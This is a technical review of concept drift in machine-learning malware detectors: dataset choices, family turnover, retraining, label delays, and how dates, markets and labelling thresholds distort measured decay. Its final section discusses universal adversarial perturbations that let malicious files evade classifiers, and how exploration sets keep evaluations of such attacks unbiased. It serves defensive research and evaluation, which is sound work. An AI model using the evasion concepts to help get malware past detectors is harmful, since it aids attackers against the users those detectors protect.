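The benign files in MB-24+ are 16,000 programs that Li and Bertino took from clean installations of Windows and common applications. The files have no dates, so the experiment breaks the requirement that both classes come from the same periods and treats benign software as unchanging. Any decay in the results must therefore come from malware. The classifier may also partly learn to recognise files from a clean Windows installation, which would raise its scores in every month.

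Windows detectors seem to degrade more slowly than Android detectors in their first year, at least with EMBER's features. The evidence covers too short a period to tell whether they avoid the sudden drops in performance that Android detectors had later.

### New families or changing families

A detector can start to miss more malware because new families appear or because known ones change. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) calls the first inter-class drift, which also includes shifts in how common each family is, and the second intra-class drift. A company facing new families needs samples of them, while one facing new variants of known families may do better with features that survive small changes to the code.

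Judging by the counts in McNdroid, a change in malware families seems to explain much of the drop between 2016 and 2017. Dowgin fell from 2,259 samples in 2016 to 32 in 2017, and Kuguo from 4,025 to 3. Both had been among the largest families in 2013 and 2014. Dnotua rose from 35 samples to 3,547 and made up 18% of the malware in 2017. A classifier trained on the earlier years was therefore tested on almost no apps from two families common in its training data and on thousands from a family that was rare in it. Dowgin and Kuguo partly returned in 2019, when LAMDA's scores were also higher. *TIF* (2025), a study of how to make Android detectors last longer, reports a similar turnover in its data, with Dowgin declining and a family called Artemis emerging.

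Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tested this kind of explanation directly. They used Transcendent, a corpus of Android apps from 2014 to 2018 that extends the *TESSERACT* data, and a linear support vector machine. The procedure was:

1. Train a base classifier on the first six months of apps.
2. Split each later month in half, and test the base classifier on one half.
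3. Train a second classifier, which they call an oracle, on the original six months plus the other half of the test month. Test it on the same apps as the base classifier.
4. Look for months in which the oracle suddenly pulls ahead, and find which families it catches that the base classifier misses.
5. Add samples of a suspected family to the original training data and check whether the score recovers.

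To measure the effect of goodware, they also trained an oracle on each test month's malware but not its goodware. It did almost as well as the full oracle, so adding the new goodware hardly helped. This is consistent with the small number of false alarms in LAMDA.

The oracle's lead over the base classifier grew most suddenly in three particular months, and the malware that only the oracle caught came almost entirely from the Airpush and Dnotua families. Adding six months of Dnotua samples to the training data improved detection considerably. Chow and colleagues conclude that the rise of these two families explains most of the drop in performance.

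The experiment is a good way to find a cause, because it changes the training data and measures the effect, but its scope is narrow. Chow and colleagues kept only the five largest of the 177 families in Transcendent to simplify the analysis. The decay looked similar on the reduced data, but a study of five families cannot show what many small ones contribute. In McNdroid, samples that were the only member of their family that year made up 5% of malware in 2014, 45% in 2017 and 63% in 2020, and such samples are hard to attribute to any family.

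It is also unclear whether Airpush counts as a new family. It was the second-largest family in McNdroid in both 2013 and 2014, so an Android classifier trained on 2014 data would probably have seen many examples of it. *TIF* reports that Airpush's features changed between its training and test periods, partly because Android's functions changed, which would make Airpush a case of change within a family. Haque and colleagues, however, list Airpush among the families whose features stayed fairly stable from year to year, unlike Dnotua, whose features fluctuated a lot around 2017 and 2018.

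BODMAS gives a clearer comparison, because Saul and colleagues report how much malware their fixed classifier missed in known and in new families. A family counts as known if it occurs in the training month. The last column combines the two rates according to the share of malware in each group:

| Month | Share from new families | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
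| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 5.2% |
| February 2020 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 4.6% |
| June 2020 | 6.8% | 4.8% | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

New families are usually harder to detect, but they are a small share of the malware, so they add little to the overall miss rate. That rate rose by about 12 percentage points between October 2019 and September 2020. Known families account for about 9.5 of those points and new families for about 2.3. In July 2020, when new families were most common, the classifier missed a smaller share of them than of the known ones.

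This suggests that known families were the main source of decay on BODMAS, in contrast to the Android results, but it does not prove that their code changed. A known family may have had only a handful of samples in the training month and become common later, in which case the detector would miss more malware even if no family's code changed. Family names are also imprecise, so antivirus engines may give an old name to a substantially new program.

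Kalný and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Singh and others that tracked several malware families over time and found no significant drift, though it covered few families and only static features.

In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of decay in the features, separating the effect of new features, which new samples introduce, from changes in how often existing features occur. Changes in existing features caused most of the decay for both Android and Windows detectors, and new features had little or no effect. This suggests that LAMDA's classifiers would not have done much better with later strings in their vocabulary, and that outdated weights are a bigger problem than an outdated vocabulary.

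*Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (2025) found that particular groups of features cause the drift, but that removing them was not enough to get good performance. This is plausible because the features that change fastest, such as the addresses of malicious servers, may also be some of the most useful before they change.

### What new labels restore

If most of the decay comes from outdated weights, retraining on recent files should help, as it did for DREBIN in *TESSERACT*. On McNdroid, Kamol and colleagues tried a method by Chen, Ding and Wagner that chooses which new apps analysts should label each month and then retrains the classifier. With 400 labels a month, about 7% of the apps in an average month, the F1 on static features was 0.87 for 2016 and 2017 and 0.71 for 2018 to 2025. The fixed classifiers scored between 0.39 and 0.44 in the earlier period and between 0.28 and 0.36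 in the later one. The method also uses a different model, so the labels don't explain the whole gap, but the gap is too large for the choice of model to be the main reason.

Retraining does not work equally well with every method. CADE, which looks for samples that differ from the training data, had an F1 of 0.52 in the earlier period and 0.21 in the later one, on the same features. The later score was worse than that of the classifiers that had not been updated.

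Retraining has less lost performance to restore on BODMAS. Saul and colleagues retrained their Windows classifier every month using labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files. Average recall over the year rose from 0.936 to 0.958, so the classifier missed about a third less malware. The BODMAS paper had already reported that choosing files at random works about as well as more complex methods.

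Haque and colleagues tested heavier retraining on LAMDA. For each year, they trained a neural network from scratch on all the data through that year and averaged its F1 over the test data for every year from 2013 to 2025. The average was 0.47 with training data from 2013 alone and 0.89 with training data from all years. The second figure is a ceiling, because that network had seen training apps from every test year. It shows that most of the loss on LAMDA comes from old training data and that later apps are not much harder to classify in themselves.

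Keeping old data is important. When Haque and colleagues updated the network using only the newest year's apps, the average was 0.83 after 2024 and 0.73 after 2025, a year with almost no malware to learn from. Keeping 200 old samples for each update raised the final average to 0.81.

Retraining every month may be unnecessary. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that were never retrained, retrained at regular intervals, or retrained only after a test detected drift. One of the tests fits a boundary around recent samples and signals drift when the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it changes by enough. It needs no labels. Retraining on this signal was nearly as accurate as retraining at regular intervals and required fewer new models. In an earlier study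 described by Kalný and colleagues, a similar approach avoided about 40% of the retraining and kept accuracy within 0.5% of the regular schedule. Both studies used Android malware, and the classifiers in Berruz Chungata and colleagues' study distinguished between malware families rather than between malware and goodware.

Studies disagree on whether retraining should also update the list of features. Kalný and colleagues cite a study by Ceschin and others in which updating both the classifier and its feature selector improved F1 by 22% on the DREBIN data and 9% on AndroZoo data, compared with updating only the classifier. That is hard to reconcile with the finding in *Is It Overkill?* that new features hardly matter. One possible explanation is that a feature selector also chooses which old features to keep, so updating it can help even if no new ones appear.

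### Labels that arrive late

All of these gains depend on having correct labels soon after the files appear, but Kalný and colleagues note that accurate labels often arrive after a significant delay.

In 2016, Miller and colleagues compared a detector trained on the labels available when each file first appeared with one trained on labels collected months later. The later labels inflated the measured detection rate by almost 20 percentage points. Any experiment that simulates monthly retraining with today's VirusTotal verdicts, including those above on BODMAS and McNdroid, has the same problem, so its results are best read as upper limits on what retraining would have achieved at the time.

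Late labels also limit how recent a detector's training data can be. If labels take six months to settle, even a detector retrained every month has no reliable examples from the last six months. The decay of a fixed classifier gives a rough estimate of the resulting loss in performance. On BODMAS the loss would have been small for most of the year, because the fixed classifier missed about 5% of malware or less until June 2020. For the Android classifier whose F1 fell to 0.76 in six months, the delay would cancel much of the benefit of retraining.

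One response to drift is to retrain without collecting new labels. Li and Bertino trained a model on labelled malware from March to May 2024 and unlabelled files from a later month, then used it to predict labels for the unlabelled files. They kept a prediction only if the model was at least 95% confident and the file resembled others with the same predicted label. This filter kept 61% of the files, and 88% of those had correct predicted labels. They then trained the final classifier on the original labelled malware and the newly labelled files, and tested it on the following month.

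This improved accuracy by up to 12.6% over a classifier without updates and came within 4% of one trained on the true labels for every new file. The method works best with at least 244 samples per class, so it may do little for a small new family. It also assumes that unfamiliar malware looks enough like known malware for the first model to classify it correctly, which is least likely when a detector most needs updating.

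Saul and colleagues tried to avoid retraining. They gave a large language model sandbox reports on each malicious program from the training month and had it write detection rules based on the suspicious behaviour. They discarded any rule that flagged a benign program from that month. Their full system, Trident, combines these rules with the decision-tree classifier and the language model's own verdict. Its F1 was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year, while the decision tree alone fell to 0.91. The rules and the language model together missed 3% to 7% of malware from known families each month.

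The behavioural data alone do not explain this result, because Saul and colleagues trained two simpler classifiers and a neural network on the same sandbox reports, and all three suffered from drift. The researchers suggest that the language model's general knowledge helped it choose behaviours that indicate malware over accidental patterns in the training month.

Snooping may have affected this result too, because BODMAS came out years before the language model's training ended, and the training data may have included information about the malware in the test months. To check this, Saul and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 malicious files from 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and used most of them to write new rules. The rules caught 93.9% of the remaining 589, compared with 94.2% on BODMAS. This is good evidence that memorised files do not explain the high recall. But the training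 and test files both came from 2026, so the check does not measure whether the rules would still work a year later.

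## How collection choices change the drift that is measured

In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on two Android datasets, API Graph and Transcendent, and all five scored higher on API Graph. Both datasets contain apps from 2014 to 2018, about one in ten of them malicious, with goodware and malware from the same months. Since both satisfy the three *TESSERACT* rules, we would expect a detector to decay at a similar rate on either.

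Two of the five are DREBIN and DeepDrebin. MalScan builds its features from the graph of which functions call which, RAMDA is a neural network that looks at permissions, system messages and sensitive functions, and HCC is the classifier by Chen, Ding and Wagner. The table gives each detector's average AUT when it trains on one year and then faces apps from the next:

| Detector | API Graph | Transcendent |
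|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The gap is between 0.16 and 0.20 for every detector, although they use different features and learning methods. That points to the data. The people who built the two corpora had made different choices when they collected the apps:

| | API Graph | Transcendent |
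|---|---|---|
| Apps from 2014 to 2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |
| Date used for ordering | First submission to VirusTotal | Date inside the app's code file |
| Labelling threshold | 15 engines | 4 engines |
| Goodware found on Google Play | 99.99% | 95% |
| Malware found on Google Play | 10% | 49% |

Most of API Graph's malware comes from VirusShare, a repository of malicious files, and much of Transcendent's comes from the Chinese market Anzhi. Chow and colleagues examined dates, markets, thresholds and dataset size, and added a fifth factor, the year a detector's training data comes from.

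### Family overlap

To compare the corpora without relying on any detector, Chow and colleagues measured the family overlap in each:

Φ = (test samples from families in the training data) / (all test samples)

The formula covers only malware and counts samples, not families. If a month has 500 malicious apps and 350 of them belong to families from the training year, Φ is 0.70, whether the other 150 apps come from one new family or from a hundred.

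With 2014 as the training year, the overlap in malware families between training and test data fell steadily from 2015 to 2018 in Transcendent as new families replaced old ones, but showed no clear trend in API Graph. Someone who had only API Graph would conclude that Android malware families were fairly stable in those years, the opposite of what they would conclude from Transcendent alone.

Family overlap is easy to interpret, but it counts a family as known even if the training data contain only one sample of it, and it does not reflect changes within a family. On the Windows corpus BODMAS, known families accounted for most of the decay, so a high overlap does not guarantee a stable score. Mistakes in the family names also affect the measure.

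### Which date an app gets

Chow and colleagues sort the dates available for an Android app into three kinds:

- A creation date records when the developer built the app. The usual one is the date inside the code file, which Transcendent uses. Attackers can easily change it, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016.
- A publication date records when the app appeared on a market, such as its upload date on Google Play.
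- A third-party date records when an outside collection received the app. API Graph uses VirusTotal's first-submission date, and LAMDA uses the date on which AndroZoo downloaded the app.

A file's creation date and its latest publication date can be years apart. If someone built a trojan in 2014 and uploaded the same file to a market again in 2017, its creation date is 2014 and its latest publication date is 2017. Security companies told Chow and colleagues that they see malware circulating years after it first appeared.

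To test whether this matters, they rebuilt Transcendent from AndroZoo, using the original creation dates, labelling threshold and number of malicious apps per month. They drew three samples from AndroZoo as it stood in May 2025 and three from a reconstruction of AndroZoo at the time of the original sampling, which left out every app it had downloaded since. The 2025 samples had a higher family overlap in 2017 and 2018 and varied less from one sample to the next. So a researcher who repeats the procedure for the same years, but does so six years later, gets a corpus with less family turnover and will probably measure less decay.

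Chow and colleagues attribute the difference to old malware that reappeared. AndroZoo may also have been slow to download some apps from 2017 and 2018, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the contents of the corpus depend on when it was sampled.

Third-party dates have a different weakness, which is that they often fall in a different month from the app's publication. Chow and colleagues took 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2023 and checked whether VirusTotal and AndroZoo had received them in the month they were published. For each month they computed the cosine similarity between the list of apps published and the list of apps received, which is the number of apps on both lists divided by the square root of the product of the lists' lengths. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. VirusTotal's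 yearly averages lay between 0.13 and 0.23. If the lists are about equally long, a value of 0.20 means that four apps in five have a VirusTotal date in the wrong month. AndroZoo's values were higher, from 0.58 to 0.76, except for goodware in 2022, which scored 0.24.

A constant delay would be harmless because researchers could subtract it. Chow and colleagues checked for one with dynamic time warping, a method that shifts and stretches one time series to fit another. They then compared the remaining distance with the distance for random dates. VirusTotal's distance was 81% to 100% of the random distance, and AndroZoo's was 61% to 90%. They conclude that neither date can stand in for publication on Google Play. The evidence is strong for VirusTotal but weaker for AndroZoo, whose dates fit much better than random ones in 2021.

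Decay probably looks milder when a study uses the date an outside collection received each app. The collection usually receives an app after its publication, so some old apps end up in the test period, where they resemble the apps the detector was trained on.

*On the relativity of time* (2022) compared six ways of dating Android apps and found that the choice significantly affected long-term performance for both static and dynamic features. *Concept drift and cross-device behavior* (2022), which studied system calls in apps from 2011 to 2018, found that a widely used date gave poor results over time and that a date from inside the app gave better ones. These results seem to favour creation dates, but a detector's score is an odd criterion for choosing a date, because a dating method can raise the score either by putting apps in their true order or by spreading old apps over the test period.

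### Which year the detector trains on

Even with a fixed corpus and fixed dates, the researcher has to decide where to cut. These are the one-year AUT values on Transcendent for three of the detectors:

| Training year | Test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

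MalScan performs worst of the three for every training year except the last, 2017, when it performs best. Two papers could therefore follow all three *TESSERACT* rules and reach opposite conclusions about MalScan because one trained on data from 2015 and the other on data from 2017. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. The effect was smaller on API Graph, where HCC's AUT stayed between 0.89 and 0.93.

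Their remedy is an averaged AUT, which they write A-AUT. The researcher trains on one block of time, tests on the next, moves both blocks forward and repeats. With *k* such splits the measure is a pair of numbers:

A-AUT = (μ, σ), where μ = (1/*k*) Σ AUTᵢ and σ = √[(1/*k*) Σ (AUTᵢ − μ)²]

If the training block has *n*ₜ months, the test block has *n*ₑ months and the corpus covers *m* months, then *k* = (*m* − *n*ₑ)/*n*ₜ, provided that the test block is at least as long as the training block. Transcendent covers 60 months, so one-year blocks give (60 − 12)/12 = 4 splits. For MalScan:

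μ = (0.45 + 0.42 + 0.53 + 0.83)/4 = 0.56

The four values differ from this mean by −0.11, −0.14, −0.03 and 0.27, which gives a population standard deviation of σ = 0.16. DREBIN's averaged AUT is 0.72 with σ = 0.06, and DeepDrebin's is 0.70 with σ = 0.10, so DREBIN scores slightly higher and varies less.

The averaged AUT is better than a single split. Its σ measures how much the years differ, though it is easy to misread as the margin of error on μ, which four splits can estimate only roughly. The mean can also hide the yearly pattern. MalScan's 0.56 on Transcendent combines three years between 0.42 and 0.53 with one at 0.83. Chow and colleagues ask for the yearly values only when several methods have similar averages, but MalScan's result is a good reason to always report them.

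An independent replication found the same dependence on the year over a longer period. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, collected 115,558 Android apps from 2011 to 2023, all from Google Play, and kept one version of each. They ran six published detectors on ten rolling splits, each with two years of training and two of testing. With equal numbers of malicious and benign test apps, the detectors' average F1 ranged from 65.1% on the worst split to 93.5% on the best. Each detector beat the others on some measure in at least one split.

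The amount of training data does not explain the bad splits. The split that trained on 2014 and 2015 had the most training apps, 34,620, and the lowest recall. Its detectors caught 74.9% of malware from 2016 but only 31.1% from 2017. When Tegegn and Rubin moved the window forward by one year and trained on 2015 and 2016, the detectors caught 83.5% of malware from 2017. LAMDA's classifiers, which trained on 2013 and 2014, also collapsed in 2017. A study that reported only that collapse would make malware from 2017 look exceptionally hard to detect, even though training data one year newer was enough to catch most of it.

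### Which markets the apps come from

Google Play dominates in western countries and other markets are more common in eastern ones, so many researchers combine several to make a corpus larger or more varied. Chow and colleagues tested the effect by taking 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play and the same numbers from all other markets together. From this pool they built training sets of 20,000 apps, half of them malicious, and test sets of 5,000, with 500 malicious apps in those shown here:

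| Training apps | Test apps | DREBIN F1 | HCC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | The same | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | The reverse | 0.08 | 0.08 |

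The detectors score highest when malware and benign apps come from different markets, because they mostly learn to recognise apps from Google Play. If the test set swaps the markets, F1 drops to 0.08, which is lower than the 0.18 that labelling every test app as malware would give.

Arp and colleagues had found a milder effect from the same shortcut in the experiment that cut DREBIN's recall from 0.964 to 0.846. It also cut the recall of OPSEQS, a detector that uses sequences of machine instructions, from 0.883 to 0.734. They had replaced the Chinese malware in both the training and the test data, so each detector could learn the new task, and the drop is roughly how much the shortcut had raised recall. Chow and colleagues changed only the test set, so their detectors kept relying on a shortcut that now favored the wrong class.

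The third row of the table matters most for measuring drift. DREBIN trained on Google Play apps scored 0.78 on that market, 0.27 on other markets, and 0.42 on an even mixture of the two. If a corpus contained only Google Play apps in its first year and gradually added apps from other markets, the monthly F1 would fall steeply even if no developer had changed anything, and the curve would look like time decay. The experiment does not show exactly how steeply, because Chow and colleagues had too few apps to split by date. If the apps from other markets were older or newer than those from Google Play, some of the difference between markets is due to age.

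Taking goodware and malware from separate markets can also hide decay. Tegegn and Rubin used VirusShare as a second source of malware and, because it has no goodware, paired it with benign apps from AndroZoo, much as API Graph does. Almost every detector scored higher on this mixture. Recall fell by an average of 2.2 percentage points between the first and second test years, compared with 12.9 points on the data from Google Play alone. Over only the eight periods that both datasets cover, the loss on Google Play data is about 14.5 points.

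Tegegn and Rubin attribute this to the shortcut. The differences between VirusShare files and Google Play apps change little from year to year, so a detector that relies on them appears to age well. File size is one such difference. The benign apps averaged 17.5 MB and the VirusShare malware 7.3 MB, and ranking apps by size alone gave an average precision of 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the Google Play data, the same ranking gave 52%.

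The best available explanation of why detectors do so well on API Graph is probably that they learn to recognize Google Play apps. Nearly all the goodware in API Graph is from Google Play, and little of the malware is, so a detector that had learned this shortcut would have a steadily low false positive rate. Chow and colleagues observed such a rate in detectors trained on API Graph, while the rate on Transcendent varied a lot. Transcendent also has the problem, because about half of its malware comes from outside Google Play, but the shortcut is less reliable there.

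Taking both classes from one market does not remove every shortcut. Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately naive classifier that uses only the names of the code packages inside an app. On their Google Play data and the VirusShare mixture, it came within about five points of DREBIN's F1 on average, and on one split it beat all six detectors. Package names carry some signal because related malware often reuses the same components, but an attacker can rename a package in minutes.

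### How many engines must agree

A labelling threshold also determines which apps enter a corpus, because researchers usually discard apps that at least one engine flags but that fall below the threshold. Chow and colleagues found that a threshold of four removes over 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine flags. Malware that 15 engines detect may also be easier for a classifier to detect.

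They resampled both corpora with thresholds of 2, 4 and 15, three times each, and measured HCC's AUT. On API Graph the results were:

| Labelling threshold | All test months | Last 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (original corpus) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

There is no sign of decay towards the end of the period at a threshold of 15, but the decay is clear at a threshold of two. The resampled versions used creation dates because Chow and colleagues could not obtain VirusTotal dates for every app, so moving from the original corpus to a threshold of four changes both the threshold and the type of date. Moving from four to two changes only the threshold.

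On Transcendent, HCC's average yearly AUT was 0.46 in the original corpus, 0.45 at a threshold of two and 0.50 at a threshold of 15. Raising Transcendent's threshold to 15, the threshold API Graph uses, therefore closes only about a tenth of the gap between 0.46 and 0.84.

The detection threshold also affects the mix of markets. Arp and colleagues found that an app drawn at random from AndroZoo came from Google Play about 80% of the time, but when they required ten detections, it came from a Chinese market 70% of the time. A researcher who raises the threshold to get cleaner labels, and takes goodware from the whole collection, ends up with goodware mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

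### How many apps are enough

Neither API Graph nor Transcendent comes with a reason for its size. Chow and colleagues started from DADA, an existing method that uses margins of error to work out how many apps a representative sample needs. They applied it to Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 in three ways:

| Sampling | Malware | Goodware | DREBIN's averaged AUT | HCC's averaged AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
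| DADA, both classes together | 206 | 26,741 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| DADA, each class separately | 19,645 | 26,946 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| The same malware with nine times as much goodware | 19,645 | 176,805 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

They call the last method STAS and recommend it. Repeated draws gave nearly identical scores, so chance is a minor concern at this sample size. However, the differences between the rows have little to do with sample size. The second and third rows contain the same amount of malware, and F1 falls mainly because there is more goodware to flag by mistake, an effect Pendlebury and colleagues had already shown. The experiment is better evidence for reporting the class ratio than for using any particular number of apps.

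Chow and colleagues released one of the STAS samples as a corpus called Hypercube. It takes all its apps from Google Play, orders them by upload date and uses a threshold of two. The best detectors score about half as much on such samples as on API Graph, but this is not a controlled comparison because the apps are also from later years.

### How common these choices are

Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and found 42 datasets. They marked each one against their five recommendations:

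- Use publication dates.
- Evaluate on several training years.
- Take goodware and malware from the same market.
- Label malware with a threshold of two engines.
- Choose a statistically representative size.

Forty of the 42 datasets (95%) broke three or more of these recommendations. Thirty-three were sampled without regard to the type of date, only seven were evaluated on different temporal splits, and seven used a threshold of two. Seventeen were large enough, but none of their papers justified the size. The two datasets that met three recommendations were Transcendent and the original *TESSERACT* data, both from teams that included Pierazzi and Cavallaro, who also co-wrote the survey.

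The 95% figure reflects how new the recommendations are as much as how careless researchers have been. Most of the datasets are older than the evidence for the rules. A dataset labeled by human analysts also fails the threshold rule, although its labels may be better. *AndroTruth*, which takes its labels from experts' technical reports, would fail for this reason.

Some of the same choices persist in newer corpora. The dataset in *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) has 40,000 apps from 2021 to 2024 and a realistic class ratio. All the goodware comes from Google Play, but some of the malware comes from MalwareBazaar, with dates from VirusTotal, because recent malware was scarce. Kamol and colleagues used a threshold of four. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of how to make detectors robust to attack, adopts an extended Hypercube with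 224,965 apps as the least biased public dataset of its kind.

### Recommendations that are open to dispute

The rule on markets has the best support. Three groups have found the shortcut, and Chow and colleagues showed it by changing only where the apps came from. Evaluating on several training years is also easy to justify, since it takes little more than computing time.

A fixed threshold of two is harder to defend. Chow and colleagues take it from Zhu and colleagues as the lowest threshold that gives stable labels, and argue that a lower threshold keeps more of the real malware population. But some apps with two detections are harmless apps that two engines misclassified, or apps with aggressive advertising, which engines classify differently. HCC's lower score at a threshold of two could mean that the added malware is harder to catch or that more of the labels are wrong. The experiment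 does not distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for which corpus to trust.

Tegegn and Rubin required five detections to keep out doubtful apps, while *Maat* had found thresholds of three or four more accurate on hand-labelled apps. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes how changes at VirusTotal affect threshold-based labels, which is a reason to doubt that any one threshold will stay accurate. Until analysts have reliably labelled a large set of apps, reporting results at two or three different thresholds seems wiser than insisting on one.

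A high threshold can also leave too few malicious apps for an evaluation. In 2025 Tegegn and Rubin required five detections and kept one version of each app, and found fewer than 100 malicious apps for each year from 2024 onwards. This shortage may be why some researchers get malware from a second source, which brings back the market problem.

Publication dates suit a test of how well a detector would screen uploads to a market, because the detector would have to judge a 2014 trojan if somebody uploaded it again in 2017. A study of how malware code changes needs creation dates, because otherwise old code counts as new. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that creation dates describe the evolution of malware, so their rule that publication dates "must" be used applies to little besides modelling a market.

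A single publication date is also often unavailable. An app on several markets has several dates, and Windows programs have no central market, so *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* uses the week of first submission to VirusTotal. Tegegn and Rubin used creation dates for Android and dropped apps with implausible dates, such as 1980. They cite *Concept drift and cross-device behavior* as evidence that the remaining dates are more reliable than VirusTotal's. Their method excludes apps whose attackers forged the date, and since 2016 it has favoured apps built with unusual tools, so the sample may be correctly ordered by date but not typical.

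Finally, the rule on markets conflicts with the usual class ratio. The 10% share of malware that Pendlebury and colleagues recommended was an estimate for Android apps in general. When Chow and colleagues drew apps from Google Play without regard to class, 206 of 26,947 were malicious, or 0.8%, and Tegegn and Rubin also put the share there below 1%. Chow and colleagues kept 10% so that datasets would be comparable, but noted that the figure may be out of date. Precision would be much lower at 0.8%, but a researcher can sample at 10% to have enough malware to measure recall, and recompute precision for the market's actual share.

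## Exploration sets for attacks that are reused

A detector's score on ordinary malware does not show how well it would detect files altered to evade it. An attacker can work out a separate change for each file, but this takes effort every time. A universal perturbation is one fixed modification meant to make many different malicious files pass as benign. Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, point out that such a perturbation would suit criminals who sell evasion as a service, because they can find it once and reuse it on every customer's files.

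They measure success with the universal evasion rate, or UER:

UER = (malicious samples misclassified once the perturbation is applied) / (all malicious samples tried)

The measured success of a reused attack depends on which samples the researcher tests it on. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea of reusing one perturbation across images in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, then reported its success on those images and on 50,000 others not used in the search. Against two of the networks, a single perturbation changed the predicted label of more than 90% of the other images. Because the search chose each perturbation to work on the training images, success on those images alone would have been weak evidence that it works on new ones.

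### Why the best of many looks too good

Suppose an attacker tries 1,395 modifications on the same 100 malicious files, and each modification would get 10% of malware past the classifier in the long run. A typical modification gets about 10 of the 100 files through, give or take 3. If the results are independent, the best of the 1,395 gets about 21 through by chance. The attacker picks that one and reports an evasion rate of 21%, but on new files it evades 10% of the time.

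Statisticians call this the winner's curse. White's test accounts for the same luck when someone picks the best of many forecasting models.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit on the bias. Let φᵢ be the measured score of candidate *i*, μᵢ its true score and *T* the candidate that the analyst picks. If each score is an average over *n* independent samples, then

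|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ √(2 *I*(*T*; φ) / *n*)

Here σ reflects how widely the result for a single sample can vary. *I*(*T*; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the measured scores, which is large if accidents of the data decide which candidate wins. A file either evades the classifier or does not, so its result is 0 or 1 and σ is at most 1/2. A choice among *k* candidates carries at most ln *k* of information. Substituting both gives

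expected bias ≤ √(ln *k* / 2*n*)

With 1,395 candidates and 100 samples, the bound is √(7.24/200), or about 0.19. With 1,000 samples it is 0.06. The bias in the example is 0.11, which is less than 0.19 because the bound allows for the worst case, a true rate of 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample.

The *k* in the bound counts every candidate the search could have selected, not only the finalists. If an attacker builds a chain of ten modifications, choosing each from the same 1,395, there are 1,395¹⁰ possible chains, so ln *k* is about 72. With 1,000 samples, the bound is again 0.19.

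The actual bias is often well below the bound. If one candidate is much better than the rest, luck has little influence on which one is picked. Candidates also tend to succeed and fail on the same files, so 1,395 modifications may behave like far fewer independent ones. But a researcher cannot know in advance how much these effects will help. Picking the candidate on one part of the data and scoring it on an independent part reliably removes the bias, however small the first part is, because the mutual information is then zero.

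### The four partitions

The part used for picking is the exploration set: samples set aside for finding an attack, used neither to train the classifier nor to report the attack's success. The part used for scoring is the adversarial test set, on which the researcher scores the finished attack once. Labaca-Castro and colleagues combined these with the usual training and test data:

| Partition | Purpose | Android | Windows |
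|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the classifier | 91,436 apps | 600,000 files |
| Exploration | Find the perturbation | 10,160 apps | 100 malicious files |
| Clean test | Measure ordinary accuracy | 50,041 apps | 200,000 files |
| Adversarial test | Score the perturbation | 4,503 malicious apps | 1,000 malicious files |

The Android classifier was DREBIN, trained on AndroZoo apps from 2017 and 2018. The Windows classifier was a LightGBM model that used EMBER features. Labaca-Castro and colleagues split the Android apps at random so that errors caused by time decay would not count as attack successes.

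The Android adversarial test set is part of the clean test set. It contains all the malicious test apps that DREBIN detects before anyone alters them. This overlap does no harm, because neither set influences the choice of perturbation. Leaving out malware that the classifier already misses is common practice, which *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) also follows, since such files need no attack. It means that the evasion rate is a share of detected malware, not of all malware. A reader who wants to know how much malware the detector would still catch has to combine two numbers:

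recall under attack = recall × (1 − UER)

A classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a UER of 30% would catch 63% of altered malware.

If the exploration set overlaps the adversarial test set, the winner's curse returns and the attack looks stronger than it is. This applies to every choice in the search, including which candidates to try. Labaca-Castro and colleagues built their Android modifications around features that mattered for benign apps in the exploration set. If they had looked for those features in the test apps, the candidates would have been fitted to the test data, even if they had chosen the best one on other data.

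Overlap with the training data has less predictable effects. A classifier usually fits its training files more closely than new ones, so a modification may fail on training malware but work on new malware, and the search would then miss good candidates. When the attacker borrows material from benign apps, however, overlap can make the attack stronger than it would be without access to the training data. DREBIN may have learned a strongly negative weight for a string from a training app, but it has no weight for a string that occurs only in exploration apps.

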